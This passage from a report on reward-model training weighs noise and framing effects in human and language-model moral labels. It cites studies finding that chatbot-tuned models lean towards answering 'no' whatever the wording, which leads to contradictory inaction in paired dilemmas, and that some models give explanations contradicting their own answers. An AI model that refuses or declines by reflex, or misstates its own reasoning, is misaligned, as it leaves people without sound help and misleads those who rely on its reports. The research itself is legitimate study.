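The difference between the two scores is therefore the logarithm of the odds. If 90% of people prefer A, the difference is ln(9), or about 2.2. If people are evenly split, it is zero.

Suppose one answer in five, at random, is the opposite of what the annotator would normally say. The share preferring A falls from 90% to 74%, and the difference in scores falls from 2.2 to about 1.0. The reward model still ranks A above B, but training pushes the language model towards A less strongly. Collecting more labels makes the 74% estimate more precise but doesn't bring it back to 90%.

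Wording can do more damage because it can reverse the ranking. Suppose that 70% of annotators favour the sure programme when a prompt describes lives saved, but only 30% do when it describes deaths. The sure programme's score is then 0.85 higher than the risky one's under the first wording and 0.85 lower under the second. A reward model trained on only one wording learns a firm preference, even though people are evenly divided overall. If it is trained on both, it may learn to favour the sure programme whenever the prompt contains "saved" and the risky one whenever it contains "die", which would pass the framing effect on to the language model.

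### How often people change their moral labels

The most detailed evidence on repeated moral judgments comes from Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*. They asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. The descriptions covered eight features, including number of dependent children, the years of life a transplant would add, and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 comparisons, and people completed up to five sessions over as much as two weeks. Six of the comparisons came up twice in every session, with the features and the patients' positions shuffled so that people wouldn't recognize them. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 passed the attention checks and finished at least three sessions.

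On average, these people changed their answer to a repeated comparison about 6% to 20% of the time. They changed it more often when the features favored different options. Ordinary annotators may change their answers even more often, since the analysis leaves out everyone who dropped out early or failed a check.

Keswani and colleagues also trained a separate model on each person's choices and tested it on choices left out of the training data. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and apparent priorities both shifted than for people who were stable in both. When they fine-tuned one language model on everyone's answers, the difference was 5 points, but this model was less accurate for every group. Some of this error is unavoidable, because no model can reliably predict an answer that the person would change the next day.

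People who took longer over the repeated comparisons gave somewhat less stable answers, even after the analysis allowed for how difficult each comparison was for them. This doesn't show that deliberation causes instability, because nobody told them to answer quickly or slowly, and people probably slow down when they feel torn. The analysis estimated difficulty from a simple model of each person's choices, which may miss much of what makes a case hard.

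Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable ratings in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people score a language model's answers, and in PluriHarms they rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100. The researchers used software to find pairs of similar items that the same person had scored, and counted a difference of at least 15 points as inconsistent. By this standard, 20% of the PRISM pairs and 36% of the PluriHarms pairs were inconsistent. One PRISM annotator scored an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

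The 36% figure is too high an estimate of the problem, because similar prompts can deserve different ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that four of the seven PluriHarms pairs differed in ways that matter, such as the age of the children someone wanted to manipulate. In the three pairs they considered equivalent, 17% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

Ghafouri and colleagues found that dropping the most inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of annotators also gave harsher ratings, averaging 13 points higher than the other half. If both halves supplied equally many ratings, dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about 6.6 points, although the paper's abstract presents the 13-point difference between the halves as the shift that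 filtering produces.

Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that unstable annotators lean towards permissive judgments. The rating scale could also explain this result. Someone who rates nearly everything between 85 and 100 will rarely change a rating by more than 15 points, so they will look both harsh and consistent even if they give their ratings little thought. The 18.6% also needs to be compared with the result of removing the same number of annotators at random, since a majority among a few people can change when any of them leave. The changed verdicts may not be better, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether this kind of filtering would improve a reward model.

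### Errors that averaging removes, and errors it keeps

Average ratings can hide large changes in individual ratings. Two equivalent prompts in PluriHarms ask how to find weaknesses in an app. The first mentions a security researcher, and the second mentions someone studying penetration testing. Although 22% of annotators rated the two prompts more than 30 points apart, the average ratings were 48.2 and 49.3 because the increases and decreases mostly cancelled out.

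In the other pair, both prompts ask how to push a nuclear reactor past its safety systems. The share of annotators who differed by more than 30 points was similar, at 24%, but this time the averages were 79.6 and 64.7. The widest spread compatible with the published categories would give a standard error of about 5 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the 15-point shift. Ten thousand more annotators reading the first prompt would only produce a more precise estimate of 79.6. (The shift may be partly reasonable, since one prompt asks to "rapidly increase reactivity" and the other to "maximize reactor power output", which sounds less destructive.)

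A standard formula separates the two kinds of error. If a developer averages n independent labels to estimate some target, then:

expected squared error = b² + σ²/n

Here b is the bias, the distance between the target and the average of infinitely many such labels, and σ² is the variance of a single label. Adding more labels shrinks the second term but does not change the first.

In an invented case, 70% of people choose the sure programme under the "saved" wording and 30% under the "die" wording, a frame gap of 40 points. The table assumes that the target is the midpoint, 50%, so either wording alone has a bias of 0.20. For a yes-or-no label, σ² is at most 0.25, and the table uses that value. Reflection roughly doubled response times in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiment, so the table assumes that 50 reflective labels take as long as 100 quick ones. The typical error is the square root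 of the expected squared error.

| Labels | b² | σ²/n | Expected squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 quick, one wording | 0.04 | 0.0025 | 0.0425 | 21 points |
| 50 reflective, one wording, gap unchanged | 0.04 | 0.005 | 0.045 | 21 points |
| 50 reflective, one wording, gap a quarter smaller | 0.0225 | 0.005 | 0.0275 | 17 points |
| 100 quick, half in each wording | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 5 points |
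| 50 reflective, half in each wording | 0 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 7 points |

Nearly all of the error in the first row is bias, so reflection would be worthwhile even if it shrank the gap only slightly. When all the labels use a single wording, 50 reflective labels have less error than 100 quick ones if reflection shrinks the gap by just over 3%. Schwitzgebel and Cushman could not rule out a 25% reduction, so the case for reflection is stronger than the experiments might suggest.

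But splitting the quick labels between the two wordings does far better than either. It needs only a second version of the prompt and works even if reflection doesn't change the gap.

The calculation also depends on how many labels each case receives. With four quick labels or two reflective ones in a single wording, random error dominates, and the quick labels are better even if reflection removes a quarter of the gap. Reflection with that effect becomes the better choice when each case would otherwise get about 14 quick labels. Developers often collect fewer, but a reward model also learns from thousands of related cases, and random errors tend to cancel across them while a shared bias does not. The effective number of labels is therefore larger than the number for any one case, though it is hard to say by how much.

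### Choosing the wordings and the target

Splitting labels between two wordings of a question helps only if the developer then averages the labels from both and assigns that average to each wording. If each wording keeps its own labels, the reward model can learn the framing effect.

Treating the midpoint as correct is also an assumption. Suppose that people who fully understood the case would choose the sure programme 70% of the time. The "saved" wording would then have given the right answer, and averaging it with the other would have introduced a 20-point error. Averaging across wordings keeps the designer's choice of words from determining the label, but it doesn't show which answer is correct. And if Mandel is right that the two versions of the disease problem mean slightly different things, they shouldn't share a label.

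Most prompts can be worded in many ways rather than just two opposed ones, so a developer could draw k wordings at random and divide the labels evenly among them. If the average answers under different wordings vary around the target with a standard deviation of τ, the expected squared error is roughly τ²/k + σ²/n. With τ at 0.20 and 100 labels in all, this is 0.0425 for one wording, 0.0125 for four and 0.0065 for ten. Someone still has to check that the wordings mean the same thing, which is not always obvious, as the reactor prompts show.

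The same approach works for other irrelevant features. Keswani and colleagues randomly placed patients on the left or right, so a preference for the patient on the left would have added noise to their data without favouring any kind of patient.

More sophisticated statistics can't make up for a lack of variation in wording. Ghafouri and colleagues discuss reward models with separate parameters for each annotator, which can give less weight to someone who answers erratically. But if every annotator saw the same wording, no model can estimate from the data how it affected their answers.

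### Written reasons and considered labels

At the end of the fifth session, Keswani and colleagues asked people to rank the features by importance and describe in writing how they had decided. They argue that alignment research needs more data of this kind, because choices alone don't show why someone changed their mind. For example, many of the more stable participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired, or worked out what they cared about most. The choices look the same either way, but a developer would want to ignore a change caused by tiredness and follow one that came from people working out what they cared about.

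However, people gave these reasons only after making all their choices, and the study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether giving reasons makes moral labels more stable.

Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, used a slower procedure to label language models' answers to moral dilemmas. After a practice batch of 51 answers, which was discarded, two trained annotators independently coded 198 answers using a written codebook. They agreed on the model's stance towards the proposed action 82% of the time. The project lead then settled the 41 answers on which they disagreed in any respect and recorded a reason for each decision. No one coded the same answers quickly for comparison, so we don't know how much the extra care improved agreement. The annotators were also judging what a model had said, which is easier to settle than whether an action is right.

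None of these studies randomly assigns annotators to give quick or reflective moral labels, and none compares AI systems trained on the two kinds of label. The closest evidence comes from psychological experiments on delaying judgments or giving reasons for them, but their participants judged a handful of cases, whereas an annotator may judge hundreds. Annotators who have fallen into a routine might benefit more than those participants from a prompt to reflect, or they might soon start ignoring it.

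### Labels written by language models

Developers increasingly use language models as annotators too. They can ask a model the same question in ten wordings with little effort, so its sensitivity to wording is easier to measure than a person's. That sensitivity has often been large in moral cases.

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, gave 22 dilemmas to 285 people in the United States and to four language models that are now several generations old (GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1). Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, reports that the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did and tended to answer "no" however the experimenters phrased the question.

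404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives an example of how LLMs' bias towards "no" leads to contradictions. You are on an important call and your roommate has a serious problem. One version asks whether you leave the call to help, and the other asks whether you stay on it rather than help. Answering "no" to both means neither leaving nor staying. People did not show this bias here or in two further studies with reworded and everyday dilemmas.

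In their last study, Cheung and colleagues looked for the cause by comparing versions of Llama 3.1. The version tuned as a chatbot showed both biases, while the version without that tuning did not. Maier told Dolan that people's ratings of a model's answers are not enough to detect such biases. This is plausible, because each "no" can look sensible on its own, and an annotator who sees only one version of a question has no contradiction to notice. But the comparison doesn't show that human ratings caused the biases, because it involves only one family of models and chatbot tuning changes many things at once.

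More recent models still have the problem. Elkins and Chun tested 16 of them, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 14 dilemmas phrased as what someone should or should not do. In one, a repairman who can't afford surgery for his daughter considers robbing a store. Commercial models from US companies agreed 40% of the time that he should rob it, but disagreed 98% of the time that he should *not* rob it. The second figure overstates their support for robbery. Across the dilemmas, human annotators found that 39 of 102 answers counted as endorsing the action did not really endorse it, often because the model's explanation contradicted what its answer implied.

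Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that even changing the option labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" affected models' moral choices.

### Whether models do better when they reason first

A language model can write out its reasoning before it answers, so researchers testing the hypothesis about reflection can see whether it followed the instruction to reflect. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) ran the largest such test in moral cases in *OMIT the Action*, writing two versions of each of 218 dilemmas. In one dilemma, you have hit a deer with your car, and a friend is ready to end its suffering. The friend waits for your instruction in the first version and will go ahead unless you intervene in the second. A model that says "no" to acting both times lets the deer suffer in the first version and lets it die in the second.

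Lee and colleagues gave eight models five sets of instructions. The table shows how often the models answered in each way, averaged over the eight.

| Instructions | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 30% | 6% | 64% |
| Reason step by step, then answer | 14% | 14% | 72% |
| State a moral principle, then answer | 21% | 11% | 68% |
| Answer, argue for the opposite, answer again | 40% | 5% | 54% |
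| Answer, imagine the other version, answer again | 57% | 1% | 42% |

Step-by-step reasoning halved the share of question pairs that models answered "no" both times, but a rise in equally inconsistent pairs answered "yes" both times offset half of that drop. Overall, inconsistent pairs fell from 36% to 28%. But for Llama 3.1 70B, one of the larger models, the share of consistent pairs fell from 84% to 75%.

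Reasoning looks better when measured by the frame gap. A double no makes an outcome more common in one version and a double yes makes it more common in the other, so each model's gap is the difference between its double-no and double-yes rates. Reasoning cut the average gap across the eight models from 28 points to 13, removing about half of the shared bias. Much of the remaining inconsistency was scatter in both directions, which distorts an average over many cases less.

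Reasoning helped only when it came before an answer. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model that has already answered "no" then generates reasons to justify that answer, much as people may use reasons to defend a choice they have already made. The instruction to imagine the other version, which is close to what Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked academics to do, gave the worst result. But it also required a first answer, so the early commitment may explain the poor result.

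One small model, Llama 3.1 8B, distorts the average for stating a principle, because it answered "no" to both versions 90% of the time when told to do so. The other seven models gave consistent answers 76% of the time when told to state a principle and 74% of the time when told to reason step by step.

The test has some limits as evidence about wording. The two versions differ in what happens if nobody acts, and that difference matters on some moral views, so a double no isn't always a mistake. Lee and colleagues also selected dilemmas that were likely to produce double noes, which were only about half as common in a random selection. They tried the different instructions mainly on small or older models.

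Some newer models have a reasoning mode that users can switch on or off. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, compared the two settings in five such models on 100 scenarios. Reasoning changed between 1% and 9% of verdicts, depending on the model. On ten pairs of paraphrases, every model gave matching verdicts for at least nine pairs in both settings. Two models matched on all ten pairs without reasoning and on nine with it.

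This null result is weak evidence about whether reasoning reduces sensitivity to wording, because the models showed almost no sensitivity to begin with. The average amount of reasoning also ranged from 33 tokens (short fragments of text) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 2,639 for Qwen3.5, so for Claude the comparison resembles a test of a very short forced delay.

Elkins and Chun found a larger benefit from reasoning in one model, Grok 4.1. They measured how much its answers varied across four phrasings of each dilemma, from 0 (no change) to 1 (complete reversal). It scored 0.20 with reasoning and 0.47 without. The two confidence intervals overlap, and two of the phrasings did more than change "should" to "should not". Still, these questions left much more room for improvement than Madur's paraphrases did.

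Reasoning can also change a model's verdicts without making them more reliable. *Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025) reports that step-by-step reasoning raised Qwen-Plus's share of "yes" answers to trolley-style dilemmas from 59% to 66%, but did not bring the model's answers closer to human ones. *Framing Matters* (2026) reports that existing remedies for framing effects in language models, including step-by-step reasoning, have worked only partly or only in some settings.

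A developer who uses models as annotators should probably let them reason before answering, but should still ask each question in several wordings and average the answers. Keeping only the questions a model answers consistently would be worse, because it would tend to remove the hardest moral questions from the training data.

Machine labels can also hide uncertainty. Elkins and Chun tested whether GPT-4o-mini could replace their human annotators. It matched the human codes 81% of the time but never used the categories for uncertain answers and refusals. A newer model, GPT-5-mini, coded every answer as support or opposition.

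### What reflective feedback offers besides stability

A stable label can still be a bad one. An annotator who rates every prompt 100 is stable, and so is one who consistently misunderstands the question. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of rating answers for helpfulness, which one annotator may take to mean informative and another to mean emotionally supportive. Each can be consistent, so repeating the question won't reveal the difference, but asking for a sentence of explanation might.

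Reasons could expose misreadings in moral cases in the same way. If someone chooses the sure programme in the disease problem and writes that it saves "at least" 200 people, they have read the number as Mandel suggests, and the developer can clarify the prompt instead of treating the answer as a moral preference. In Elkins and Chun's sample, 13% of the models' answers came with reasoning that contradicted them, which a developer training on the answers alone could not have noticed. The rate may differ for people, but someone who misreads a "not" could easily give a label that contradicts their reasons.

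An explanation can show that someone misunderstood the case even if the reasons they give didn't cause their judgment. This holds even for people who can't cite the principle behind their judgment, like many of Cushman, Young and Hauser's participants.

People may also be more willing to stand by a considered answer. Keswani and colleagues argue that users would have more reason to trust an AI system aligned with the preferences they think it ought to follow. It also seems fairer to train a system on answers that people had a chance to think about, especially for decisions such as who gets a kidney. But none of the studies here asked annotators whether they would prefer a system to learn from their quick or their reflective answers. Even if they preferred the reflective ones, that would not show that those answers were less sensitive to wording, since giving reasons can also make people more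 confident in an answer that the wording suggested.

The strongest argument for reflective labels is that reflection sometimes changes verdicts under every wording, as it did when it made academics judge Push and Drop more harshly. If a developer wants to know what people think after reflection, quick labels will then be biased, however many wordings they cover. Suppose that reflection lowers support for the sure programme by 15 points under both wordings. One hundred quick labels split between the wordings then have a bias of 0.15 and an expected squared error of 0.025, while 50 reflective labels split in the same way have an expected squared error of only 0.005. In this example, reflection is well worth having half as many labels, even though it leaves the frame gap unchanged.
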